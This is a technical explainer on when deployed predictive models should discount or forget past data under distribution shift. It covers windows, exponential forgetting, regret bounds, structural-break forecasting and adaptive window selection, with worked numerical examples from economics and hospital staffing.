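# When deployed predictors should remember past data and when they should forget it

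## The setting, the terms and the arithmetic of memory

A deployed predictor is a model in regular use that turns current information into a forecast of something nobody has yet observed, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, next week's hospital admissions or whether a card payment is fraudulent. Many models keep learning after release, updating their parameters before the next forecast, once the operator has compared the last one with the outcome. Because the conditions that produce the data also change, someone has to decide how much weight to give old outcomes. Econometricians study this decision under the heading of structural change, engineers under adaptive filtering and computer scientists under concept drift.

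*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026), a survey of the computer-science branch, describes the usual scheme as "test and then train", in which the model forecasts the outcome for each input and learns from the pair only after the true outcome is known. The running record of errors therefore measures performance on data the model had not yet trained on. In practice, outcomes can arrive late. Security analysts, for example, may need months to settle whether a file was malicious, and a model cannot adapt to a change until it receives outcomes that reflect it. The arithmetic below assumes no such delay.

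### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a change over time in the process that generates the inputs x, the outcomes y or the relation between them. The literature calls a change in the frequency of different inputs, P(x), "virtual drift". This can happen while the relation P(y|x) stays the same. Khan and Sadaoui give the example of a weather model that learned from autumn data and now runs in winter. The winter readings are unfamiliar, but a given reading still indicates the same weather. The literature calls a change in the relation itself "real drift". For example, when a new strain of an illness appears, the same symptoms point to a different diagnosis than before.

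If only the inputs have changed, old pairs of input and outcome are still true examples of the relation, so discarding them wastes evidence, although a model may still do badly on inputs that were rare in its training data. If the relation has changed, training on the old pairs teaches the model a relation that no longer holds. A change in the inputs can also be noticed sooner, because inputs are visible on arrival, whereas detecting a change in the relation typically requires outcomes, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out.

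Shifts also differ in how they unfold over time. A structural break is abrupt and lasting. Shopping habits, for example, changed within days when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Gradual drift takes much longer, as when a machine wears out and the same sensor readings come to indicate a different condition. Conditions can also recur, as holiday spending does every December, and data from a year ago may then be more useful than data from last month. In the quiet periods between shifts, the relation does not change appreciably.

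### The error of a window

The simplest way to forget is to use a window, which means fitting the model only to the most recent w observations and weighting them equally. The advantages and drawbacks are easiest to see in the most basic forecasting problem, estimating a mean. Each observation is the current mean plus independent noise with variance σ², and the forecast is the average of the last w observations.

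Suppose that the mean jumped by an amount δ and that k observations have arrived since. A window no longer than k contains only new data, so its expected squared error is the noise term σ²/w. A longer window still holds w − k observations from before the break. They pull the average away from the new mean by δ(w − k)/w, and the expected squared error becomes

σ²/w + (δ(w − k)/w)².

The first term shrinks as the window grows. The second term, the squared bias, rises with the share of old data in the window. With σ = 1 and ten observations since the break, the formula gives the following errors.

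| Window w | No break | Break of δ = 0.2 | Break of δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.060 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.046 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.042 | 0.82 |

When the break is as large as the noise, the window of 100 does eight times worse than the window of 10. When the break is a fifth that size, the window of 100 does more than twice as well, even though nine tenths of its data predate the break. The ninety old observations bias the average slightly, but averaging only the ten new ones leaves a larger error from noise. Old data stop helping at some break size between these two.

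The ranking also changes with time. For δ = 1 the window of 100 starts with a much larger error than the window of 10, but its error falls as new data fill it. At k = 70 the two are equal at 0.10, and from then on the window of 100 is better. An experiment in *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) shows the same sequence in a working anomaly detector (a model that flags unusual records), with training windows of between 100 and 2,000 observations. After the shift, the version with the largest window adapted more slowly than the one with the smallest but ended with the best performance. A window of 1,000 came second by a clear margin and recovered considerably sooner. Before the shift, window size hardly mattered. The paper attributes this mainly to pre-training, which had already taught the detector the early conditions, so a short window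 did less harm.

A similar calculation applies to gradual drift. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, study a mean that moves by at most Δ from one period to the next, with one observation per period. In a window of w observations, the mean at the oldest one can differ from the current mean by up to (w − 1)Δ, while the noise in the average falls like 1/√w. Balancing the two gives a best window of the order of Δ^(−2/3). Leaving constants aside, a drift of 0.001 per period calls for a window of about 100, and a drift eight times as fast calls for about 25. The remaining error grows like Δ^(1/3), so it only doubles when the drift is eight times as fast.

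### Exponential forgetting

A window gives each observation full weight until it drops out. The usual alternative reduces the weight gradually. At every step, the model multiplies the weight of each past observation by a forgetting factor γ, a number just below 1, so an observation i steps old has weight γ^i.

The memory length, h, is the sum of these weights, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *The Silent Scholar Problem*, derive the same figure from the update. Let N be the effective number of observations in memory. Each step shrinks N to γN and adds one new observation, so N settles where N = γN + 1. With γ = 0.95, N settles at 20, where the 5% lost at each step equals the one observation added. For a window, the memory length is w.

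For the mean, exponential forgetting needs no archive of past data. Once the start-up phase is over, the new estimate is γ times the old estimate plus (1 − γ) times the new observation. Yuan and Lamperski (2019), in *Trading-Off Static and Dynamic Regret in Online Least-Squares and Beyond*, derive this rule, with larger steps at the start, from least-squares fitting with a forgetting factor. Two properties follow. In a quiet period the variance of the estimate settles at

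σ²(1 − γ)/(1 + γ),

and after a break of size δ the bias that remains once k new observations have arrived is

δγ^k.

With σ = 1 again, a memory length of 20 (γ = 0.95) has a steady variance of 0.026, and a memory length of 1,000 (γ = 0.999) has one of 0.0005, about a fiftieth as much. The short memory loses half its bias in 14 observations after a break, while the long one needs 693. Twenty steps after the break, 36% of the bias remains in the short memory and 98% in the long one. For a break of δ = 1, the total squared errors are then 0.15 for the short memory and 0.96 for the long one. For a break of 0.1, they are 0.027 and 0.010, so the long memory has the smaller error although it has barely begun to adjust.

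"Memory length" means different things in the two schemes. A window of 20 contains no old data after 20 steps, while exponential forgetting with h = 20 still has more than a third of its bias left. But the steady variance of exponential forgetting equals that of a window of 39, because the down-weighted observations still help to average out noise. So h is a good guide to how quickly a model forgets, but only a rough guide to how much data it uses.

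Schulz, Hanck and colleagues (2026) tested forgetting on a much harder estimation problem in *Online Conditional Vine Copulas*. A copula is a function that describes how several quantities move together, separately from how each behaves alone. They simulated five variables whose dependence on one another varied with other observed quantities, fitted their model to 700 observations and then forecast the next 300 one at a time, updating the model after each. They multiply past information by (1 − γ), so their γ is zero when nothing is forgotten, whereas the forgetting factor used here is one. They tried γ values of 0, 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, which correspond to forgetting factors from 1 down to 0.98 and to memory lengths from unlimited down to 50 observations.

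When the simulated process stayed stable, the model without forgetting gave the best forecasts. In a second simulation, one coefficient switched from 0.25 to −0.25 at observation 750, fifty steps into the forecasting period. This time the mildest forgetting tested gave the best forecasts, with a factor of 0.9975 in this report's notation, or h = 400.

It is a little surprising that such a long memory performed best after an abrupt break. At the end of the simulation, observations from before the break still make up about 49% of the total weight at h = 400, compared with 75% when all observations count equally. At h = 50 they make up less than 1%, yet that setting performed worse. The likely reason is that the model has many coefficients to estimate, including those of ten irrelevant inputs that the researchers added as noise, and the break changed only one part of the relation, so old data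 were still useful for estimating the rest. The result comes from a single break design, and the researchers tested no value between 400 and unlimited, so 400 indicates a rough range for the best setting rather than its exact value.

### Regret and path length

The formulas so far rest on a model of the noise and a known break. Researchers in online learning, the theory of models that learn one observation at a time, prefer a yardstick that needs neither. Let x_t be the learner's choice at step t, for instance its estimate of the mean, and let f_t(x_t) be the loss it incurs once the outcome is known. Regret over T steps is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single choice in hindsight:

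Regret = Σ f_t(x_t) − min over x of Σ f_t(x).

A fixed benchmark is too easy to match when conditions change. If the mean is 0 for 500 steps and 1 for the next 500, the best constant under squared error is 0.5. A learner that forecasts 0.5 throughout has no regret at all, and it is wrong by half a unit at every step. Dynamic regret replaces the constant with a sequence of choices u_1, …, u_T that may move:

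Dynamic regret = Σ f_t(x_t) − Σ f_t(u_t).

How hard it is to keep up depends on how far the benchmark travels. That distance is the path length, which Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, credit to a 2003 paper by Martin Zinkevich:

P_T = Σ ‖u_t − u_(t−1)‖, summed from t = 2 to T.

Path length alone does not separate a break from a drift. A benchmark that rises from 0 to 1 has a path length of 1 whether it jumps once or takes a thousand small steps. Path length also counts a return to earlier conditions the same as a move to new ones, so a benchmark that swings between 0 and 1 ten times has a path length of 10, although it takes only two values.

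The best possible choice at each separate step is a problematic benchmark for the learner. In the mean-estimation problem, that choice is the observation itself, noise included. With σ = 1, successive observations differ by 1.13 on average, so this benchmark has a path length of about 1,130 over a thousand steps even if the mean never moves. Zhang and colleagues warn that a learner built to do well against it will overfit. Useful dynamic regret guarantees hold for any benchmark sequence and depend on its path length.

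Yuan and Lamperski connect path length to the forgetting factor. Their theorem covers losses with enough curvature, among them squared error on bounded data, and benchmarks whose path length is at most V. For γ close to 1, the upper limit that they prove for dynamic regret is roughly

a·T/h + b·log h + c·h·V + d,

with a, b, c and d positive constants. The structure is that of the window formula again: the first term falls as memory lengthens, and the term in V grows with it. They also give a forgetting factor that balances the terms. For 10,000 steps, with the learner's choices confined to within one unit of zero, their rule puts the memory length at about 3,070 when the benchmark stands still, 283 when its path length is 1 and 28 when its path length is 100. These settings are right in their order of magnitude and are not exact optima, but they show how strongly the answer depends on V,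 which is a property of the whole period, including the part that has not happened yet.

### Why the best memory is unknown in advance

Every rule above requires information that the operator does not have. The window formula needs the size of the break and the time since it happened. Han and colleagues' best window depends on the pattern of the shift, and they note that such information is "generally unavailable in practice". *Discounted Online Convex Optimization* (Yang, Yang and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of stock prediction, where volatile markets call for faster forgetting than stable ones and the right discount factor may change over time.

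The data cannot settle the question right after a break either. With σ = 1, the average of ten new observations has a standard error of 0.32, which is larger than a break of 0.2. Even if the old mean is known exactly, it takes about 100 new observations before a break of that size equals two standard errors. A break of 1 takes only four. Small breaks therefore take much longer to detect than large ones. The same limit applies to a change detector, a rule that raises an alarm when the data indicate a shift, because it relies on the same observations.

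Theory offers partial solutions. Zhang and colleagues run many learners side by side, each tuned to a different path length, and average their choices with weights that shrink exponentially with each learner's total loss since the start. This achieves dynamic regret of order √(T(1 + P_T)) without needing the path length in advance, and they prove that no method can improve on that order in the worst case. Han and colleagues compare the averages from short and long windows and treat any disagreement beyond the expected noise as a sign of bias. Their estimate performs nearly as well as the best window would have. Both guarantees hold only up to constant factors, and Han and colleagues' also up to a logarithmic factor. These factors can matter a good deal on a real series of a few hundred observations.

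An operator who must fix one memory length for years has a harder choice, because it depends on how often breaks will come. With σ = 1, the expected squared error at each quiet step is 0.025 higher for h = 20 than for h = 1,000. After a break of size 1, the longer memory accumulates about 490 more in expected squared error than the shorter one during its slow recovery. The two have equal total expected error if such a break happens once in roughly 19,500 observations, provided that the effect of each break has faded before the next. For breaks half that size, the figure is about 4,900. In daily data, 19,500 observations span 53 years, so a century-long record would be expected to hold about two breaks at that rate, too few to tell whether the true rate is higher or lower.

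## Economic forecasts after a break: when old data still help

Economists often forecast series such as inflation and output growth with a linear regression, which multiplies each of several known quantities (the regressors) by a coefficient and adds up the results. They estimate the coefficients from past data, but the coefficients can change, for instance when a central bank adopts a new policy. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that re-estimating them only from data since the change often discards too much of the older data.

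They study a regression with a single structural break, where choosing a window trades bias against estimation error, as it does for a mean. The noise may also change at the break, and older observations are certain to reduce estimation error only if the noise was no greater before the break than after it. The best window therefore includes a larger share of old data when the break is small, when it happened recently, or when the noise increased at the break. If the noise rises and the coefficients stay the same, the whole record gives the best coefficient estimates, because the old observations still follow the current relation and are more precise than the new ones. The forecaster should then rely on recent data alone only for the margin of error.

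### The critical break size

Estimating a mean is again the simplest case. Let T be the number of observations and k the number since the break. By the window formula, the average of the k new observations has an expected squared error of σ²/k, and the average of all T has one of σ²/T + (δ(T − k)/T)². The full sample is better when

δ²(T − k)²/T² < σ²(1/k − 1/T) = σ²(T − k)/(kT).

Multiplying both sides by T²/(T − k)² and taking square roots gives the critical break size:

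δ < σ√(1/k + 1/(T − k)).

With T = 100 and k = 10, the right-hand side is 0.33σ. It is also the standard error of the estimated break (the average of the new observations minus the average of the old ones). A forecaster who must use either all the data or only the new data should therefore ignore a break smaller than the typical error in measuring it.

Using some of the old data can work better than using all or none of it. For a mean with constant noise, Pesaran and Timmermann's formula puts the best share of old data in the window at σ²/(2kδ²). At the critical size in the example, that is 45%, or a window of 18 observations of which 8 are old. This window's error is 0.078σ², compared with 0.10σ² when using all or none of the old data. Adding the first old observation to the new ones reduces the error whenever δ is below σ√(1 + 1/k), which is 1.05σ here. One old observation therefore helps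 even when the break is as large as the noise, but it reduces the error by less than 1%.

### Known and unknown break dates

*A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting under square error* (Boot and Pick, 2017) extends the critical size to regressions with several coefficients. It measures how far the break moves the forecast, given the regressor values at the time of forecasting. If the break date is known, forecasts from the full sample and the post-break sample are equally accurate when this movement equals one standard deviation of the forecast distribution. For a mean, this condition is the formula above. Large changes in two coefficients can cancel out in the forecast, and a change in one coefficient hardly matters when its regressor is close to zero.

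Boot and Pick test whether the break exceeds the critical size, whereas standard break tests check only whether the coefficients changed at all. At the 5% level and with a known break date, the squared ratio of the estimated break to its standard error must exceed 7.00 in their test, compared with 3.84 in a standard test. In the example, the forecaster drops the old data only if the estimated break reaches 0.88σ, but a standard test would report a break at 0.65σ.

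In practice the date is usually unknown too. Boot and Pick analyse breaks small enough to stay uncertain even in long samples, and no method can reliably estimate the date of such a break. Dating the break too early includes old data in the post-break sample, and dating it too late leaves out new data. Either mistake makes the post-break forecast less accurate, so the critical size rises to as much as three standard deviations, or a full σ in the example. When Boot and Pick applied their test to a large set of US economic and financial series, breaks that mattered for forecasting were two to three times rarer than a standard test indicated. Acting only on those breaks also gave a lower average squared error than acting on every break the standard test found.

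### Selecting one window or averaging over many

Pesaran and Timmermann propose several methods for a forecaster who knows neither the date nor the size of the break. Cross-validation selects a window by its past performance:

1. Reserve the most recent part of the data, a quarter of it in their simulations, for evaluation.
2. For each candidate starting date, fit the model to the data from that date up to the start of the evaluation period and forecast the next observation. Then add that observation to the data, refit and forecast again, until the data run out.
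3. Choose the starting date with the smallest average squared error, fit the model from there to the present and make the real forecast.

Forecast averaging avoids having to choose a single window of past data. The forecaster fits the same model to windows of every length, all ending at the present, and averages the forecasts with equal weights. A variant gives more weight to windows with smaller past errors, and online methods extend this idea by revising the weights after each new loss. A forecaster who wants a single window can instead choose one through a sequence of tests on nested windows.

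For a mean, the effect of averaging can be calculated exactly. The latest observation belongs to every window and the oldest to only one, so the weights decline smoothly with age. With 100 observations, the last ten carry 33% of the total weight, compared with 10% in the full-sample mean. The table gives the expected squared errors for σ = 1 and ten observations since the break.

| Method | No break | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.33 | δ = 1 |
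|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 observations | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.100 | 0.820 |
| Last 10 only | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Best single window | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.078 | 0.099 |
| Average over all 100 windows | 0.019 | 0.038 | 0.070 | 0.474 |

For the two smaller breaks, averaging does better than even the best single window, which no forecaster could identify without knowing δ. It can do so because it keeps all the old observations at reduced weight, while a single window must either count each one fully or drop it. But after a large break, the old observations still have two thirds of the weight, and the error is almost five times that of using the post-break sample alone.

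Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations show much the same pattern in a regression with two regressors, the previous value of the series and one outside variable. The table below gives mean squared forecast errors relative to those of forecasts that use the full sample. Each sample has 100 observations, and any break comes after the 75th. The small break raises the coefficient on the outside variable from 1 to 1.5, and the large one raises it to 2. In the last column, only the standard deviation of the noise changes, from 1 to 4.

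| Method | No break | Small break | Large break | Noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-break data, true date | – | 0.75 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| Post-break data, estimated date | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| Estimated best share of old data | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 1.19 |
| Cross-validation, no date | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 1.03 |
| Forecast averaging, no date | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 1.04 |

In the table, averaging is the best feasible method after the small break, and estimating the break date is best after the large one, which is easier to locate. Cross-validation is at a disadvantage when the break is late because it needs 25 observations for evaluation and at least ten for fitting. No candidate window can therefore start after observation 65, so each includes at least eleven observations from before the break.

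The third row uses the formula for the best share of old data, with estimates in place of the true break date, break size and noise levels. After both breaks in the coefficient, it does slightly worse than dropping the old data altogether, which is a little disappointing for the theory. Errors in the estimates evidently outweigh the benefit of the formula. Hirano and Wright (2018), in *Analyzing Cross-Validation for Forecasting with Structural Instability*, get the opposite ranking in large-sample calculations, but also by a small margin. Old data can clearly help, but when the break is small, calculating how much of it to use is less reliable than averaging.

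### Monitoring for breaks and then switching

These methods don't address how a forecaster should react to a break as it happens. *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2013) compares two strategies. One is to monitor for breaks and change the model after detecting one. The other is to use a break-robust method, which always gives recent data more weight and doesn't require detecting a break.

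Their change detector keeps a running total of forecast errors. At each step, the forecaster fits the model to all the data so far, forecasts the next observation, scales the error and adds it to the total. Positive and negative errors largely cancel while the coefficients are constant, but after a break that biases the forecasts, the errors accumulate in one direction. The detector raises an alarm when the total crosses a boundary. The researchers set this boundary by simulation to keep the probability of a false alarm at or below a chosen level despite repeated testing.

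The forecaster then treats the date of the alarm as the break date, waits for a few more observations (five in the simulations), and fits a model to the new data alone. Over the next f periods, the forecast combines this model with the full-sample model, and the weight on the new model rises in equal steps until the forecast uses only the new model.

In the simulations, each forecast depends on the previous value of the series and a constant. Forecasting starts after 100 observations, a single break comes at observation 110 and the series ends at 150. Eklund and colleagues report root mean squared errors as ratios to the error of a forecast that uses the full sample. These ratios are closer to one than ratios of mean squared errors would be. When the constant jumped from 0 to 1.2, monitoring with f = 20 reduced the error only slightly, with a ratio of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for forecast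 averaging and 0.75 for a window of 20 observations. Without a break, monitoring matched the full sample with a ratio of 1.00, while averaging had a ratio of 1.01 and the window 1.09.

The gain is small partly because the switching schedule is slow. With f = 60, even when the alarm came at the moment of the break, the new model could have at most 57% of the weight by the end of the simulation, and the ratio for the same jump was 0.98. A faster switch would presumably have gained more after large breaks but done more harm after false alarms.

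The next test used 94 British quarterly series from 1977 to mid-2008 and 97 American ones from 1960 to the third quarter of 2008. The benchmark was a regression of each series on its own previous value, fitted to all the data available at the time of each forecast. The table shows the mean ratio of root mean squared errors across series. The last two rows use exponential forgetting. The first of these has a memory length of 20 quarters, and the second averages three forecasts with memory lengths of about 10, 5 and 3 quarters.

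| Method | UK 1992–99 | UK 2000–08 | US 1975–86 | US 1986–97 | US 1998–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, 40 quarters | 0.978 | 0.972 | 1.011 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Window of 40 quarters | 0.957 | 0.925 | 1.033 | 0.999 | 1.002 |
| Forecast averaging | 0.918 | 0.903 | 1.032 | 0.987 | 0.952 |
| Forgetting, h = 20 | 0.925 | 0.914 | 1.043 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Forgetting, h = 10, 5 and 3 | 1.054 | 1.029 | 1.221 | 1.145 | 1.307 |

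Forecast averaging had or tied for the lowest mean error in four of the five periods. In the fifth, the United States in 1975–86, every other method did worse on average than using the full sample. Averaging was significantly worse for 12 of the 97 series in that period and significantly better for none. Overall, the gains were larger in Britain than in the United States. A test on the complete record found breaks in 33 British series and six American ones.

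Some individual series had much larger losses than the average. For the worst British series in 1992–99, averaging raised the error by 27% and the shortest memories more than doubled it, while monitoring raised it by only 5%. On this evidence, monitoring suits someone who mainly wants to avoid a bad result on any one series, although it raised the error of one American series by 62% in the final period. Both datasets contain revised figures that forecasters did not have at the time, and both end before most of the damage from the financial crisis had appeared.

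### Choosing the discount rate from past errors

Very short memories gave poor results, so forecasters need a way to set the forgetting factor. Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Adaptive forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change*, choose it using past forecast errors. For each candidate value, the forecaster computes the one-step forecasts it would have given in the past, using only the data available at each date, and adopts the value with the smallest average squared error. The same procedure can select the length of a window. They prove that, in large samples and under several kinds of trend and noise, the forecast is about as accurate as one that uses the best fixed setting.

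Their result for a break in the mean shows how long such a method takes to respond. Suppose that the noise is independent over time and the forecaster is choosing a window of length H. Over T past forecasts, estimation noise adds roughly σ²T/H to the total squared error. The break adds about δ²H/3, because the bias starts at δ and falls to zero as new data fill the window. The sum is smallest at

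H = (σ/δ)√(3T).

The selected window may still contain pre-break data until roughly this many observations have arrived since the break. For T = 200 and a break as large as the noise, the wait is about 24 observations, whereas by the critical-size formula the post-break average beats the full-sample average after only two. The wait is this long because the selection rule scores each window on its whole record, and long windows did best during the long quiet period.

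Even so, the method recovers most of the available gain. Giraitis and colleagues simulated 200 observations in which the mean rose from 0 to 1 at observation 160. They compared the squared error of each method's next forecast with the error from using the full sample. The ratio was 0.61 for the post-break average, 0.65 for exponential forgetting with a selected rate and 0.69 for a selected window. When nothing changed and the noise was independent, the selected rate had an error 8.5% above that of the full sample, while averaging over windows raised the error by only 0.3%.

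On the same 97 American series, with forecasts from 1992 to 2008, exponential forgetting with a selected rate had a mean squared error of 0.88 relative to the regression on the previous value. The median ratio across series was only 0.98, so a minority of series accounted for most of the improvement. Forgetting at the selected rate was significantly better than the regression for 22 series and significantly worse for four. A fixed forgetting factor of 0.9 was also significantly better for 22 series, but significantly worse for 31.

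Forecast averaging had a mean ratio of 4.92 in this comparison, although it had done well in Eklund and colleagues' test on these series. The results probably differ because Giraitis and colleagues averaged plain means of past observations, while Eklund and colleagues averaged regressions that included the previous value. Many economic series change slowly from quarter to quarter, and a plain mean over long windows does not account for this.

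A short selected memory does not prove that a break occurred, because recent values can also help predict the next one when the process is stable. In a simulation with no break and a correlation of 0.7 between successive observations, exponential forgetting with a selected rate had 37% lower squared error than the full-sample mean.

Hirano and Wright analysed cross-validated windows and found that choosing a starting date by past errors can also be erratic, because the evaluation period is short and chance has a large influence on the choice. They propose averaging the candidate starting dates, with weights that fall exponentially with each one's past squared error, and then fitting one model from the resulting date. In their large-sample calculations for a break halfway through the data, averaging reduced the excess risk, the expected squared error beyond unavoidable noise, from 8.0 to 3.8.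 For a break three quarters of the way through, averaging raised the excess risk from 10.3 to 16.9 because it pulled the starting date back towards the middle of the sample.

They also tried eight ways of selecting a window on 210 American quarterly series from 1959 to 2017. On average, ordinary cross-validation gave a root mean squared error 1.7% above that of the full sample, while the smoothed version gave one 0.5% below it. Estimating the number and dates of breaks gave the best forecasts for almost half the series, but it found no break in 68% of them and so used all the data. The full sample is therefore hard to beat for a typical economic series, and the case for shorter memory depends on the minority that do change.

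### What the results assume

Pesaran and Timmermann's proofs require regressors that are independent of the noise at all dates. A regression on the series' own past values violates this condition, so adding older observations may not increase the bias at every step. Most of the simulations and tests described above use such regressions, so the practical evidence for keeping old data does not depend on the condition. The copula simulation by Schulz, Hanck and colleagues adds some support from outside linear models, because the mildest forgetting gave the best forecasts after a break.

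Squared error matters to the argument because it lets lower variance offset a small bias. If forecasts that are too low do much more harm than forecasts that are too high, as with demand for hospital beds, the direction of the bias also matters and the critical size no longer applies. Forecasters can still use cross-validation and averaging if they score past errors with a loss function that reflects this difference.

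The number and pattern of breaks also matter. Eklund and colleagues simulated a mean that shifted every two periods on average, with the shifts adding up. The shortest memories had 0.13 times the root mean squared error of the full sample, compared with 0.46 times for averaging. In their simulations of regressions on the previous value, each break replaced the coefficient with a new one drawn from a fixed range. Old conditions therefore stayed roughly representative, and the shortest memories were never the best choice. The formulas for the best window also assume that no further break occurs between the last observation and the outcome being forecast. If one does, even the ideal window for the current coefficients will produce a biased forecast.

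## Hospital staffing and market risk: choosing the window by tests

A hospital that schedules nurses a week ahead has to estimate demand from past weeks, and a shortage does more harm than a surplus. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Huang and Wang, 2023) uses a series of tests to choose the window of past data for this kind of decision. The tests compare losses, so they work with squared error and with a loss function that penalises shortages more than surpluses.

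Their data are 260 weekly counts of emergency-department visits for vomiting in New York City, from January 2019 to December 2023. They assume that a hospital needs one nurse for every three visits, with a loss of 0.7 for each missing nurse and 0.3 for each surplus nurse. Scheduling one more nurse therefore reduces the loss by 0.7 if demand exceeds the number already scheduled and adds 0.3 if it does not. The expected reduction and increase balance when the schedule covers demand with a probability of 70%, so the best number of nurses is the 70th percentile of demand. The natural estimate from a window of past weeks is the 70th percentile of demand in those weeks.

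Huang and Wang call their procedure stability-based adaptive window selection, or SAWS. In each period it works as follows:

1. For every window length k, find the decision that would have had the lowest average loss over the last k periods.
2. For every shorter window i, apply the decision from window k to the last i periods. Subtract the average loss that window i's own decision has on the same periods.
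3. Reject window k if any of these gaps exceeds a threshold set for window i.
4. Use the decision from the longest window that survives.

The gap is never negative, because window i's decision is by definition the best one for the last i periods. The threshold allows for this advantage. It is high when i is small, because the best decision for two or three periods depends heavily on noise, and it falls as i grows.

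### One break worked by hand

The procedure is easiest to follow when estimating a mean under squared error, where the gap equals the squared distance between the averages of the two windows. Suppose the last eight observations, oldest first, are 9, 11, 10, 9, 11, 14, 16 and 15. The level jumped from about 10 to about 15 just before the last three observations. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold for window i is 4/i, a longer window fails when its average lies more than two standard errors from the average of the last i observations.

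| Window | Average | Gap on last 1 (limit 4) | Gap on last 2 (limit 2) | Gap on last 3 (limit 1.33) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | – | – | – | survives |
| 2 | 15.5 | 0.25 | – | – | survives |
| 3 | 15.0 | 0 | 0.25 | – | survives |
| 4 | 14.0 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 1.00 | fails |
| 5 | 13.0 | 4.00 | 6.25 | 4.00 | fails |
| 6 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 9.00 | 6.25 | fails |
| 7 | 12.3 | 7.37 | 10.33 | 7.37 | fails |
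| 8 | 11.9 | 9.77 | 13.14 | 9.77 | fails |

The longest surviving window is 3, which contains exactly the observations since the break, and the forecast is 15. Window 4 includes one observation from before the break and narrowly fails only one of its tests. With slightly different noise it would have survived, and the forecast would have been 14.

Fitting every possible window in every period is slow, so Huang and Wang also give a faster version, which they use in their experiments. The longest window it tries is one period longer than the window it chose last time, and the shorter ones are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In the example it would try 1, 2, 4 and 8, keep 2, and try 1, 2 and 3 in the next period. It never goes back to data older than the window it kept. If it cuts a good window from 100 periods to 10 by chance, the window takes at least 90 more periods to grow back.

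### Why the procedure does not need the size of the drift

Each threshold depends on the amount of data in the shorter window, the number of quantities to estimate and the noise, but not on how fast conditions change. This is enough to choose a good window. Let K be the longest recent window over which any change is too small to matter compared with the noise. K is unknown, but on the data in any shorter window, the decision based on K should do almost as well as the decision based on that shorter window. With suitable thresholds, K therefore passes its tests with high probability, and SAWS chooses K or a longer window. A longer window must also pass its test against K, which means that its decision performs almost as well as K's on the data in K. In both cases the result is close to what K would have given.

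The regret bounds add up the extra loss over all periods. Huang and Wang divide the N periods into segments within which the best decision moves too little to distinguish from noise. With one observation per period, this means a movement of order 1/√k in a segment of k periods. Let J be the smallest number of such segments. For losses with enough curvature, such as squared error in the mean problem, the extra loss per period is of order 1/k once k periods of a segment have passed. These losses sum to only a logarithmic term over each segment, so total dynamic regret is of order J, apart from logarithmic factors. The nurse cost has a sharp corner instead of a smooth minimum, so theory guarantees only that the extra loss per period is at most of order 1/√k. The total is then of order √(JN), which doubles when the number of segments quadruples.

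Huang and Wang also prove that for any method, there is a series with the same number of segments on which its expected regret is at least a constant times these amounts. A better rule can therefore improve the constants and logarithms but not the general rate, unless it uses further information. Hospitals have such information, since some illnesses return every winter, and Huang and Wang suggest adding forecasts of the changes as a next step.

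The number of segments can describe a series better than its path length. Suppose the best decision alternates between two values 0.01 apart for 10,000 periods. The path length is about 100, and the bound based on it is of order 10,000^(2/3), or about 460. But the two values differ by no more than 1/√10,000, so the whole series is one segment, and the segment bound grows only logarithmically. A long memory is therefore the right choice here, even though conditions change at every step.

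Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, had already proved a related result for a single point in time. They consider a family of classifiers, such as all straight-line boundaries between two classes, whose flexibility they measure by a number ν called the VC dimension. Earlier theory assumed that the operator knew a limit Δ on the shift per step. It fixed the window before seeing the data, at about (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), and obtained an error of order (νΔ)^(1/3) beyond that of the best classifier. Mazzetto and Upfal's method needs no such limit. With high probability, its error is within a constant factor of the smallest value, over all window lengths r, of

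√(ν/r) + D(r),

plus a minor term for the number of windows tried. D(r) is the largest difference between the current distribution and any distribution in the last r steps.

The algorithm starts with one observation and keeps doubling the window. Before each doubling, it compares the last r observations with the last 2r and measures the largest difference in average error for any classifier in the family. It doubles the window if noise could explain the difference and otherwise stops at r. To find the largest difference, it reverses the class labels in the newer half of the data and trains a classifier on both halves together. If the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed, a classifier gets wrong in one half what it gets right in the other, so its combined error stays near 50%. If the relation has changed, some classifier can do well on both halves.

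When the data have not changed, the method uses at least half the record and has almost the usual error for stable conditions. If the relation alternates slightly at every step, with Δ = 0.001, the older rule stops at around 100 observations and guarantees an error of order 0.1, while the adaptive method's guaranteed error falls towards order 0.001 as the record grows. However, the constant in the proof exceeds 20, so the theorem describes how the error scales with the data but does not guarantee a small error on a short series. For classifiers, Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that no method can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

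Mazzetto and Upfal's procedure stops growing the window if the average error of any classifier in the family has changed noticeably, even if nobody would use that classifier. SAWS shortens the window only when the decision from the longer window performs worse on recent data, so it can keep data from before a shift that left the best decision unchanged. This fits the finding from economic forecasts that old data often still help.

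### Results for nurses and electricity

For the New York data, Huang and Wang compared SAWS with fixed windows of 1, 2, 4, 26, 52, 104 and 208 weeks. SAWS had a lower average cost than all of them, by 3% to 64%. Using data from more than six months back cost twice as much as using only the previous week's data.

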